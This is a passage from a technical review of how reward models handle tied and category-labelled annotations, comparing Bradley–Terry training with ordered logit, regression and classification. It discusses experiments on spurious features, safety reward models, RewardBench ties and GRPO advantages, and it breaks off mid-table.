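where $\alpha$ is the share of strict pairs and the two $v$ terms measure how much spurious features vary within strict pairs and within ties.

If ties vary five times as much as strict pairs, making them 10% of the data cuts the spurious weight to 64% or less, and making them 30% cuts it to 32% or less. If they vary only as much as strict pairs, the bound is $\alpha$, the share of strict pairs, so 10% ties might remove only a tenth of the weight. Category labels often produce far more ties than 10%. In the legal project of Franzone and colleagues, two thirds of all comparisons were tied, which would cut the spurious weight to a third or less if the tied answers were equally good.

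### Experiments with known spurious features

Moya and colleagues tested the theory in settings where they knew which features were spurious. They began with linear models that had five causal and five spurious features. The spurious weights shrank as the share of ties rose to half, in line with the formula. In another test, they reversed the spurious correlation after training. Accuracy stayed just below chance even as the number of strict pairs grew from 200 to 50,000.

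These tests support the theory's account of ties better than its account of where spurious weights come from. In one of the linear set-ups, the simulated preferences depended on both the causal and the spurious features, so some weight on the spurious features was correct.

The next experiment used a neural network that received a scrambled mixture of the features and had to find the useful ones itself. When the researchers reversed the spurious correlations, a network trained on strict pairs chose the better item only about 25% of the time. This is well below chance, so the network was still relying on the correlations it had learned, even when they favored the worse item. Accuracy stayed at that level as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once the training set had 32,000 pairs. Ties made little difference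 in small datasets, where estimation error dominated.

The last experiment used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, to choose between two hotels. A hotel's true value depended on features such as price, distance and star rating. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, did not affect the true value but tracked it almost perfectly in the 5,000 strict training pairs.

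The team made ties from hotels of nearly equal value and labelled them at random. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, the details followed the hotels' true values, so the two hotels differed little. Ties were 30% of the training data in both cases. The table shows how often each model chose the better hotel:

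| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

A small share of ties had a large effect. In a separate set of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose by 11.4 percentage points when ties made up 10% of the data and by 22.3 points when they made up 50%.

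The models trained with ties also saw more data, which could explain some of the improvement. Thornley and colleagues reply that additional strict pairs didn't help the neural network, and that informative ties helped more than the same number of non-informative ones. The second point is stronger because it comes from the same task, but it doesn't show how much of the gain from non-informative ties came from the extra data.

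For category labels, the non-informative ties are probably the better guide. Nobody selects within-class ties for their contrast in length or tone, and if those features correlate with quality, they will vary less within a class than across classes. The researchers also knew that the tied hotels were nearly equal because they had computed each hotel's true value, which category labels don't provide.

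### Choosing the most useful ties

If some ties help more than others, a developer may want to train on only the best ones. Training on a tie changes nothing if the model already gives both responses the same reward. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore first train a model on strict pairs alone, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and select the ties with the largest reward gaps.

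A large gap is useful because it produces a stronger pull and suggests that the two responses differ in features the model relies on. If the spurious differences follow a normal distribution with the same shape as in the strict pairs, the expected reduction in spurious reliance is proportional to $\Delta\tanh(\Delta/2)$. A tie with a gap of 2 should then reduce spurious reliance about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. This is an average, and some ties increase spurious reliance because of how the features interact.

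The team tested the method on a harder version of the hotel task and on a task about safety. In the second task, the safe response to a request was always the preferred one, but in training it also usually contained more blue-diamond emojis. The researchers made each tie by copying a preferred response and changing only its spurious details, for example by deleting every diamond. They then trained new models on 5,000 strict pairs plus selected ties from a pool of 2,000. The table shows accuracy with the spurious correlations reversed:

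| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps | All 2,000 ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |

Without ties, the hotel model scored 30.5%. A selection method that needs more computation estimates each tie's effect from the curvature of the loss. It did about as well as ranking by gap on hotels and slightly worse on emojis. The advantage over random selection also appeared in Qwen3-4B, a larger model from Alibaba, although the team ran that test only once.

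Training with all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on the emoji task under the original correlation from 96.1% to 92.6%, as one would expect if the diamonds had been helping the model predict the labels. Accuracy on the hotel task didn't fall.

The timing of the ties mattered too. When the team continued training the existing hotel model instead of starting again, using all the ties raised accuracy on the reversed test to only 80.2% and made the model more sensitive to the spurious hotel details than before. Adding ties to a finished model may therefore hide a shortcut without removing it.

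Ranking tied pairs by score gap is riskier when the ties come from category labels. In these experiments, the tied responses had the same content, so any gap between them was spurious. But two answers labelled "good" may have a large gap because one is longer, or because one is much better. Selecting the largest gaps would include both kinds of pair, so training would push hardest against some of the model's correct judgements.

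### Other ways to obtain ties

Developers can also create ties. Thornley and colleagues suggest asking a language model to change a response in many ways without changing its quality, then having people or other models check the result. Training on these ties could reduce reliance on spurious features that nobody has identified, as long as the two versions happen to differ in them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes a method that rewrites one response in a pair so that its causal attributes match the other's, leaving only spurious differences.

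It also describes a cheaper method, which pairs two existing answers with an unrelated question. Neither answers that question, so the pair counts as a tie. Moya, Matlia and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover these ties, because the two answers usually differ in content as well as style. Training on them could therefore also reduce the weight on causal features.

Ties can also come from annotators who declare them after comparing two responses. Thornley and colleagues have the impression that some companies already collect these ties but leave them out of training.

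### Slight preferences and aimed preferences

Thornley and colleagues favor random labels on ties over training on slight preferences between nearly equal responses, because the winners of slight preferences still tend to have slightly more of any spurious feature that correlates with quality. Random labels on a tie remove that correlation entirely. Close calls also take more work to judge, and length or tone is most likely to mislead a judge when the real difference is small. If the longer response usually wins close calls for that reason, training on them could increase the weight the reward model gives to length.

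Another alternative is aimed preferences, in which the better response has less of the spurious feature, such as a short correct answer paired with a long wrong one. Thornley and colleagues accept that aimed preferences reduce a spurious weight faster than ties do. However, the developer has to know which feature to target, and training on too many pairs like the one above could make the model penalize length, whereas ties stop having an effect once the reward gap reaches zero.

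They also argue that ties nearly match aimed preferences when the spurious weight is large. That is true if each tie appears in both orders, which takes two training pairs. At a gap of 4 in favour of the longer response, an aimed preference pushes back with a strength of 0.98, and the two orders of a tie push back with a combined strength of 0.96. If each tie instead appears once with a random label, its average strength is 0.48, about half that of an aimed preference.

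### A tie is only as good as its judge

A commenter on the post by Thornley and colleagues raised a more basic problem. Developers can't observe whether two responses are equally good, only whether they look equally good to a judge. The commenter imagined a quick judgement that correlates with real quality at 0.8 and a careful one that correlates at 0.95. If the strict pairs come from the quick judgement and the ties from the careful one, training on the ties can make the reward model rely less on features that mislead only the quick judgement. It can't correct errors that the careful judgement also contains, as one of the post's authors agreed.

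Ties from a biased judge can even preserve a spurious weight. Suppose a judge treats one extra unit of length as making up for half a unit of quality. When this judge declares a tie between responses of different lengths, the longer one is lower in quality. To give both the same reward, a linear model has to weight length half as heavily as quality, so training on these ties pushes it toward that ratio.

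The strict pairs and the ties both come from the same category labels, so the ties are judged no more carefully than the strict pairs. If annotators are more likely to call long answers good, that bias affects the ties too.

### When tied responses differ in quality

Even with an unbiased judge, responses in the same category can differ in quality, and half-and-half labelling reduces the weight on whatever separates them. Take the earlier linear example in which length is unrelated to quality and strict pairs give weights of 0.20 to quality and 0.16 to length. Suppose ties are two thirds of the data and vary in length as much as strict pairs do. The weights then depend on how much the tied responses vary in quality:

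| Average squared quality difference in ties, relative to strict pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Length weight divided by quality weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties in training | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

When tied responses differ in quality as much as strict pairs do, the weights on quality and length shrink by the same factor, so length stays just as important relative to quality. Ties help only if they reduce differences in quality more than differences in length. Sorting responses into categories by quality should usually do this, since it narrows the range of quality within each class, but a broad class may not narrow it much.

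Moya and colleagues also found that imperfect ties still worked. However, the spurious features in those ties varied 50 times as much as the causal ones, and two answers that merely share a label are unlikely to match that closely on causal features.

The log-odds example shows the same drawback without assuming a linear model. If annotators mark one response good 90% of the time and another 50% of the time, independent labels give the first response 45% outright wins, 5% losses and 50% ties. Splitting the ties evenly raises its share of wins to 70%, so the fitted gap is $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. Dropping the ties gives a gap of 2.20. With rates of 99% and 90%, dropping the ties gives 2.40 and splitting them gives 0.18.

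There is a simple formula behind these numbers. When ties count as half a win, the first response's share of wins is $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_1 - p_2)$, and the fitted gap is

$$\log\frac{1 + (p_1 - p_2)}{1 - (p_1 - p_2)}$$

So splitting ties makes the reward gap depend only on the difference in the chance of a good label, rather than on the difference in log-odds. For small differences, the gap is about twice $p_1 - p_2$. A fall from 99% to 90% produces the same gap as a fall from 55% to 46%, which again suits "helpful" labels better than "safe" ones.

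The formula also holds when the two labels are not independent. In the earlier example of correlated labels, dropping the ties left a reward gap with no upper limit, but splitting them still gives a gap of 0.85. A developer whose annotators label all the responses to a prompt in one sitting therefore has a reason to split ties that is unrelated to spurious features.

As with the tie models, splitting ties changes the spacing of the rewards but not their order if the developer compares all the responses equally often. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that half-wins break the model's assumptions about probability but can work well for estimating strengths. Statisticians have found similarly small effects on order in other fields. *The Bayesian Spatial Bradley–Terry Model* (2020) applies several treatments of ties to comparisons of the wealth of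 urban areas in Tanzania. The rankings from picking winners at random had a correlation of 0.993 with those from half-wins and 0.995 with those from dropping ties. Dropping ties made the estimates for the richest and poorest areas more extreme. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) reports that Davidson's tie model performed significantly worse than simple rules, such as half-wins and dropping ties, in tests on comparisons of machine-learning algorithms.

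These studies give each item its own strength, so they can't show what happens when a network scores new responses using shared features. In such a network, shrinking the score gap between one pair of responses can also weaken a useful feature's effect on the scores of other responses.

A developer can limit the compression by giving ties less weight, since even a small share of ties helped in the hotel experiment. But the gaps can still shrink a lot when most comparisons are ties. If each tie counts a tenth as much as a strict pair, the gap between the 90% and 50% responses falls only from 2.20 to 1.85, while the gap between the 99% and 90% responses falls from 2.40 to 0.99.

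## Fitting the categories without turning them into comparisons

Annotators who sort responses into categories don't compare them with each other, so ties within a class appear only when a developer later pairs the labelled responses. The developer can instead train the reward model to predict each response's label separately, which leaves no ties to drop, split or model.

### A hidden score cut by thresholds

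The standard tool for ordered labels is the ordered logit model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh set out in 1980. It assumes that an annotator perceives a response's score $r$ plus some logistic noise, and picks a category according to where the total falls between fixed thresholds. Three categories need two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$:

$$P(\text{acceptable or good}) = \sigma(r - \tau_1), \qquad P(\text{good}) = \sigma(r - \tau_2)$$

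The probability of exactly "acceptable" is the difference between the two. Training adjusts the network and the thresholds together to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. (Afsharrad and colleagues use thresholds in the same way, but to cut the gap between two responses into grades.) With thresholds at −1 and 1, the model predicts:

| Score | Bad | Acceptable | Good | Average label (0, 1, 2) |
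|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 73% | 22% | 5% | 0.32 |
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 5% | 22% | 73% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.7% | 4% | 95% | 1.95 |

A "good" label always pushes the score up and a "bad" label always pushes it down, but an "acceptable" label pulls it towards 0, the midpoint between the thresholds. At a score of 2, an "acceptable" label pulls the score down with a strength of 0.68. So if annotators always call two responses acceptable, both scores settle at 0, although no training example compares them. If annotators always call a response good, or always call it bad, no finite score is best, and the order among responses with the same label again depends on the network and on when training stops.

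The ordered logit model is also related to counting pairs. *Resources for Ordinal Regression Models* lists the Wilcoxon rank-sum test as a special case of the model. This test compares two groups by counting how often a member of one outranks a member of the other, with each tie counting as half.

### Regression and unordered classification

A simpler method numbers the categories 0, 1 and 2 and trains the network to predict the number by minimising squared error, so the best prediction is the average label. This numbering treats the step from bad to acceptable as equal to the step from acceptable to good. The ordered logit model avoids that assumption by learning its thresholds.

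If the ordered logit model is correct, regression still puts responses in the right order, because the average label rises with the score, but it spaces them differently. Moving from a score of 2 to a score of 4 cuts the chance of a bad label from 5% to 0.7%, but raises the average label by only 0.26. For "safe" and "unsafe" responses, this compression makes the difference a developer cares about most look small.

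Regression handles the earlier choice between the gamble (good 70% of the time, otherwise bad) and the always-acceptable response better than the ordered logit model does. A developer can make regression rank the always-acceptable response first by numbering bad, acceptable and good as 0, 5 and 6. The ordered logit model can't be adjusted this way. Wherever its thresholds are, it scores the always-acceptable response midway between them and scores the gamble higher whenever good is more likely than bad.

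It also underestimates the risk of a bad label. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the gamble's best-fitting score is 1.43, which implies an 8% chance of a bad label when the true figure is 30%. This happens because a single score can't represent a response that annotators label either good or bad but never acceptable.

Unordered classification gives each category a separate output, so the developer can choose a value for each category and average those values, weighted by the predicted probabilities. However, the training loss ignores the order of the categories. If a response is labeled good and the model gives that label a probability of 40%, the loss is 0.92 whether the model puts the other 60% on acceptable or on bad. This hardly matters with plenty of data, but with little data, ignoring the order discards useful information.

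### What single labels keep

Fitting labels directly preserves the absolute level that comparisons within a prompt lose. In an ordered logit model, a score above the upper threshold means the response is more likely than not to get a good label. Wang and colleagues found a similar advantage in a regression model trained on helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. Its predictions mostly stayed within that range and kept the ratings' meaning, so a 3 still meant "mostly helpful". The scores of their best Bradley–Terry model ran from −33.5 to 2.65 on the same benchmark and could be interpreted only relative to other responses to the same prompt. They therefore recommend regression for filtering training data, where a developer may want to discard everything below a fixed standard.

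Fitting the categories directly also keeps prompts on which every response got the same label. If a model answers a question well 90% of the time and a developer samples six independent answers, all six will be good 53% of the time. Within-prompt comparisons would discard more than half of such prompts.

Fitting the categories directly also removes the weights that come from counting pairs. In the earlier example with six good responses, one acceptable and one bad, the bad response appears in seven of the 13 strict pairs and each good response in two. In a direct fit, every response counts once. But six of the eight labels are still "good", so a developer who worries about rare bad responses may want to give them extra weight.

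A drawback of using all this information is that labels depend on the prompt as well as the response, so a network can lower its loss by learning that answers to easy questions are usually good. That helps with a fixed cut-off but not with choosing between two answers to the same question. Comparisons within a prompt cancel the prompt's effect, so the network can lower its loss only by learning differences between the responses.

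### Winners and losers as single labels

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, tested how much a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry structure. They argue that it only needs to rank any two responses, even to different prompts, in the same order as their true quality, a property they call order consistency. As an alternative, they split each compared pair into two separate examples, label one "winner" and the other "loser", and train an ordinary classifier on them. They use the classifier's log-odds of "winner" as the reward.

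They also prove that a model which closely matches noisy annotations will mostly match the true order, if annotators make fewer mistakes when the gap in quality is larger. The guarantee is weak. For a model that agrees with 99.5% of annotations, the proven lower bound on correctly ordered pairs is at most about 72%, so the case for the classifier depends on the experiments.

In those experiments, Sun and colleagues used existing reward models as simulated annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. They trained small reward models on fixed numerical representations of the text, then used each one to pick the best of 500 responses. Classifiers usually picked better responses than Bradley–Terry models, except when fewer than 10% of the annotations were wrong. The quality of the classifiers' picks also fell less as the annotations became noisier.

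This is only indirect evidence about category labels, because whether a response is a "winner" depends on the response it was paired with, and a category label does not. Splitting pairs therefore discards information, whereas fitting category labels directly does not. Still, the results suggest that noisy labels, at least, are not a reason to require pairs.

The same project also tested comparisons between responses to different prompts. Two answers to the same question often have similar quality, which makes them hard to compare. Under one of the project's simplified models, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average quality varies as much between prompts as quality does within each prompt, the project's formula gives 72.5% for pairs drawn across prompts.

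Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons did better than those trained on as many same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when the researchers chose two middling responses out of ten for each prompt, and cross-prompt comparisons did no clear harm when they chose the best and the worst. Randomly chosen responses differed in quality about as little as the middling ones, so closely matched responses, the harder case, may be typical.

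A developer with category labels can make cross-prompt comparisons without further annotation, by pairing a good answer to one question with a bad answer to another. The simulated annotators scored every response on a single scale, but human annotators may hold answers to easy questions to a higher standard than answers to hard ones. "Good" would then mean different things for different prompts.

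### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

HelpSteer2 allows a more direct comparison, because Wang and colleagues collected ratings and preferences for the same responses. The team did not let annotators call two valid responses equal, because it wanted to discourage noncommittal answers. The team then averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair and rounded the result, which still left 22% of pairs with a preference of zero, meaning a tie. It removed these pairs. Regression can keep them, because each response's rating is a usable label even when the two ratings are equal.

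The next table adds regression to the earlier RewardBench results and breaks the scores down by category:

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Regression and the scaled loss differed by 0.3 points on 2,985 prompts, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. The scaled loss did better when training began with the ratings, scoring 93.7, presumably because comparisons can separate responses with the same rating. Extrapolating in the direction of the comparison stage raised the score to 94.1.

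These Bradley–Terry models learned from newly collected comparisons, which a developer with only category labels doesn't have. That developer would have to make pairs from the ratings, which worked less well in the team's early tests. So on this dataset, regression on the ratings did as well as training on real comparisons, and apparently better than training on pairs made from the ratings.

The score of 94.1 put the model first among more than 140 on RewardBench in October 2024, but it no longer ranks first. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, which also used a scaled Bradley–Terry loss, led the benchmark in May 2025 according to *Amulet* (2025), and *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) lists its score as 95.0. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that QRM-Gemma-2-27B, which uses a form of regression, ranked third in September 2025.

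High scores on the original RewardBench now mean less, partly because some training sets overlapped with its prompts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced a harder test with new prompts, and models score about 20 points lower on it. More recently, *Human-AI Curation Synergy* reported that plain Bradley–Terry models with at most 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million carefully selected pairs, achieved the best results on seven benchmarks. The choice of loss may matter little with that much good data.

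Labels can also depend on whether annotators see responses together or one at a time. In *MENLO* (2025), a study of how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, AI judges graded responses from 1 to 5 with a detailed rubric. They graded more accurately when they saw two responses side by side than one at a time. Their agreement with human preferences improved by up to 18 percentage points, and giving the judges three graded examples closed little of the gap. The judges still gave each response its own grade, so a developer could show annotators two responses together and fit the reward model to each label separately.

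### Categories as bands on a nine-point scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* describes a reward model that predicts a whole distribution of scores. The model reads one response and assigns a probability to each whole number from 1 to 9. For a preferred response with probabilities $p_+(s)$ and a rejected one with probabilities $p_-(t)$, training maximises the chance that a score drawn from the first is higher:

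$$P(\text{preferred scores higher}) = \sum_{s > t} p_+(s)\,p_-(t)$$

The reward is then the average of the distribution. Using the single most likely number instead produced many ties and lowered accuracy by 8.7 to 17.5 points.

So far the scale has no fixed meaning. A further step, Region Flooding Tuning, uses category labels to supply one by assigning bad responses to the band 1–3, normal ones to 4–6 and good ones to 7–9. In its simplest form, the sum counts only scores inside the correct bands. For a good response paired with a bad one, every score in the first band beats every score in the second, so the sum becomes

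$$P(\text{good response in 7–9}) \times P(\text{bad response in 1–3})$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the loss splits into two terms, one for each response. For pairs from different categories, this simple form is therefore unordered classification, and the loss is the same whether a good response scores 7 or 9. "Flooding" enlarges the permitted region from a square to a triangle, so higher scores for the preferred response and lower scores for the rejected one again improve the objective. Removing flooding lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on tasks with checkable answers.

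The bands did more to make the scores meaningful than to improve how they ranked responses. At 32 billion parameters, the bands cut the calibration error (the average mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy) from 10.6% to 5.2%. On 200 responses experts had picked as clearly good or clearly bad, they pushed scores towards the correct ends of the scale. Accuracy on the checkable tasks rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points across four model sizes, but average accuracy over all four benchmarks fell slightly for three of the four sizes. The researchers attribute the drop to noise in the category labels, which came mostly from an AI annotator.

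More careful manual labels gave steadier gains. On the role-playing data, with general preferences added, the bands raised the share of top-scoring responses that were good from 54.1% to 55.8%. Bradley–Terry with a margin reached 53.4%. Because this data included preferences within categories, the results don't show how well the bands would work with category labels alone.

### Joining classification with an order of severity

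A developer can combine the two kinds of training. *Think Before You Score* (2026) describes a reward model for image generation that scores each image separately but also learns from comparisons during training. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) do something similar for safety and measure what each part contributes.

The model takes a written safety policy and a conversation as input, and its reward is the log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe". One loss trains it to predict safe and unsafe labels, and a second trains it on pairs whose order of severity is known. Most of these pairs contain the same response under a stricter and a more lenient version of one rule, and the response should get a lower safety score under the stricter version.

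To make the rules, a language model lists types of violation within a category such as violence, sorts them by severity, and writes some rules that forbid only the worst few and others that forbid more. Because language models don't always write the rule they were asked for, the team kept a pair of rules only if a statistical test showed that the stricter one caught nearly everything the lenient one did. Of 100 pairs checked by hand, 85 had the intended order.

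The team also varied the policies by adding and removing whole categories of forbidden content. The next table shows the effect of adding the severity pairs and then the varied policies. F1 is a measure of classification accuracy that penalises both missed violations and false alarms, here on policies absent from training. The last two columns show how often the model put a pair in the right order:

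| Training | F1 on new policies | Calibration error on new policies | Rules of different strictness | Human safety preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 82.4 | 0.141 | 58.3% | 66.1% |
| Severity pairs | 81.5 | 0.123 | 76.2% | 76.6% |
| Severity pairs and varied policies | 94.6 | 0.076 | 78.2% | 76.3% |

Without the severity pairs, the model classified responses fairly well but did little better than chance at ordering rules by strictness. Safe and unsafe labels don't record how severe a violation is, and fitting them directly does not add that information. The severity pairs supplied it and had almost no effect on classification. Varied policies improved classification on new policies by 13 points but left the ordering almost unchanged.

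Jiang and colleagues credit the severity pairs with most of the improvement in calibration, but the table doesn't support this. The error fell by 0.018 when they added the pairs and by 0.047 when they added the varied policies. The pairs helped more on one of the other two datasets for which they report calibration.

### The annotator's scale

The main objection to fitting labels directly is that the model inherits each annotator's scale. Suppose a lenient annotator's threshold for "good" is 0 and a harsh annotator's is 2. The lenient annotator will label a response with a score of 1 "good" 73% of the time, and the harsh one 27%. A model trained without annotator identities has to treat this gap as a difference between responses or as noise. If harsh annotators happen to label most of the long answers, the model will learn that long answers are worse.

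Comparisons can avoid this problem. Sun and colleagues describe an annotator's judgement of a response as its true quality plus a personal bias. When the annotator compares two responses, the two biases affect the result only through their difference.

Converted pairs have this protection only when the same annotator gave both labels, as Bao and colleagues ensured. If a lenient annotator calls one response good and a harsh one calls an equally good response acceptable, the conversion records the first response as better, though neither annotator said so.

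## Does sharing a category mean being equally good?

Two responses can share a category label because they are equally good or because the scale is too coarse to separate them. Two pupils who both answer 12 to "What is 7 + 5?" get the same mark because their answers are identical. But two essays can both be marked "good" when a teacher using a finer scale would have given them different marks. The right way to handle a tie depends on which case it is, and the labels alone don't show that.

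A training target of 0.5 is correct when two responses in the same category are equally good for the purpose at hand, but wrong when the scale was too coarse to separate them. Suppose the better of two "good" essays would win 80% of direct comparisons. Its reward should then be 1.39 higher than the other's, but half-and-half labelling and tie models both pull that gap towards zero.

Without the tied pairs, the reward gap between two answers in the same category depends on what the network learned from strict pairs. This often helps with the essays, because a clear argument probably separates excellent essays from decent ones as well as good from bad. With the sum, the network will still give "12" and "The answer is 12" slightly different rewards, even though the annotator had no reason to prefer either. Half-and-half labelling can reduce this needless gap, but it can also erase a real difference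 in quality.

A single dataset can contain some ties between equally good responses and others between responses that differ in quality. In the legal project of Franzone and colleagues, tied refusals were equally good for most purposes, but tied unsupported answers were not always. Equality also depends on the purpose, since two correct proofs are equally good to someone checking the result but not to someone choosing one for a textbook.

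### A test with equally correct answers

*RewardBench 2* has a subset called Ties for cases where the correct answers really are equally good. It contains 102 prompts, each with several correct answers and many wrong ones. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven correct answers. The team wrote the prompts by hand with help from AI models.

The score for this subset combines two tests. The first is whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. The second is whether the margin between the correct and incorrect answers exceeds the spread between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. Both invented reward models for responses A to E pass the first test. Model 1 also passes the second, with a margin of 3.9 and a spread of 0.2, but Model 2 fails it, with a margin of 0.1 and a spread of 7.1.

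The team wants scores to differ less among correct answers than between correct and incorrect ones, so that RLHF pushes the language model towards correct answers more strongly than towards any particular one. If "red" and "green" are both correct but "red" scores far higher, training teaches the model to answer "red" every time.

Leading models did fairly well. The highest Ties score among the top models that the team lists was 90.6, from an AI judge called LMUnit. The model with the best overall score, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, got 81.2 on Ties, and a smaller model from the same series got 67.4. The team also trained its own reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss on two collections of preference pairs. The table shows the Ties scores of the best model for each combination:

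| Starting model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Models trained with the same loss scored between 56.0 and 87.6. A reward model can give correct answers fairly similar rewards without a special loss for ties, but the result depends heavily on the data and the starting model. The combined score doesn't show whether a low-scoring model ranked wrong answers above right ones or rewarded some right answers much more than others.

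Scores on the Ties subset correlated less than scores on most other subsets with how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers on other benchmarks. The team attributes this to those benchmarks not testing the same skill. Best-of-N selection also only requires the top-ranked answer to be correct, so the spread in scores among correct answers doesn't affect it.

*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out this subset because it doesn't fit an evaluation with one correct answer among four. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) does too, even though it studies whether reward models express the right degree of confidence.

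### Ties that come from the scale

In *IdeaReward*, by contrast, every pair of ideas that the integer-rating judges tied had a known winner. One part of the benchmark paired an accepted conference paper with a rejected one whose average review score was at least half a point lower. Most of those ties therefore came from the judges and their scale rather than from equally good ideas.

A finer scale reduces ties but doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Reward models with continuous outputs tied far less often, yet the general-purpose ones in the comparison ordered the review-based pairs correctly only 48–52% of the time, which is about chance. The best AI judge scored 62.8%, with each tie counted as half correct. The reward model that the team trained on research ideas tied in at most about 1% of cases and scored 67.8%.

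Averaging repeated ratings is another way to break ties. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, trained a judge that writes a critique of one response and then scores it from 0.0 to 10.0. They compared its scores for pairs with a known preference, and again counted a tie as half correct:

| Scores averaged per response | Exact ties | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.2% | 77.2% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 79.6% |
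| 8 | 0.47% | 81.4% |

Song and colleagues cite the high tie rate as one key reason averaging helps, but breaking ties can't explain the whole gain. Averaging eight scores broke ties in just under 8% of pairs. Because each tie already earned half credit, breaking all of them correctly would have added less than 4 points. Accuracy rose by 4.2 points, so averaging must also have corrected some pairs that the judge had ordered wrongly.

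A falling tie rate doesn't prove that the tied responses differed in quality. If a judge gives each of two identical responses a 7 or an 8 at random, single scores tie 50% of the time, but averages of eight scores tie only about 20% of the time. The difference is due entirely to chance. Only the judge's accuracy in picking the better response when ties are broken shows whether it found a real difference, and measuring that accuracy requires an outside record of which response was better.

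### Differences that annotators miss

Matching labels can also hide a large difference that the annotator didn't notice. Two programs may both look good to someone who has a minute to read them, although one contains a security flaw. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model of comparisons around this problem. If $\Delta$ is the reward gap that an annotator would see after full deliberation, the log-odds of choosing the first response are

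$$\eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\beta$ measures how much attention the annotator can give to the relevant difference, and $\eta$ covers everything else that affects the choice, such as order or format. Both can vary across pairs. Bradley–Terry is the special case with $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$.

A choice can therefore be close to 50–50 because the responses are similar (Xing's "hard because close") or because the difference is hard to see ("hard because hidden"). With $\eta = 0$, the better response has a 55% chance of winning if the true gap is 0.2 with full attention, or if the true gap is 2 with $\beta = 0.1$. Bradley–Terry training assigns both pairs a gap of 0.2.

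More votes from the same annotators only measure the 55% more precisely. Xing proves that for any set of choice probabilities and any proposed rewards, some values of $\eta$ make the two consistent, so researchers can't tell from the votes alone which rewards are right. Even when researchers know how attentive annotators are, low attention makes votes much less informative. By Xing's formula, identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 82 votes for the hidden gap of 2, compared with at least 2 votes if annotators are fully attentive.

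Uneven attention can also put responses in the wrong order. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. Annotators see the difference between B and C clearly, but only faintly see that A is better than either. Most annotators prefer the better response in every pair, yet Bradley–Terry training scores B highest because B's large majority over C outweighs A's small majorities over B and C.

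Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 votes from Arena, after excluding ties and rarely compared pairs of chatbots. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds formed cycles, which no single set of scores can represent, compared with 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The difference is statistically significant but small. Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters could also create cycles, so the result doesn't show that limited attention was the cause. Missed differences might also be most common among the excluded ties, which made up 31% of votes.

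The model concerns comparisons, but the same problem can affect labels on single responses. If annotators label both programs good because they missed the flaw, half-and-half labelling teaches the reward model that the flaw doesn't matter. Dropping the tie avoids this, and the reward model may still learn to penalise the flaw from strict pairs in which annotators caught it. This is a strong reason to be cautious about training on ties for safety, where the most important differences may also be the hardest to see.

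### Small gaps in policy training

The spread among responses in one class has its largest effect when a developer uses the reward model to train a language model. Under the standard RLHF objective, a gap of 0.1 between two correct answers changes their relative odds only slightly unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model is very weak. But a popular training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), rescales the rewards. It samples a group of answers to one prompt and gives each answer an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely:

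$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The table shows what each version does with groups of eight answers:

| Rewards in the group | Advantages with division | Advantages without division |
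|---|---|---|
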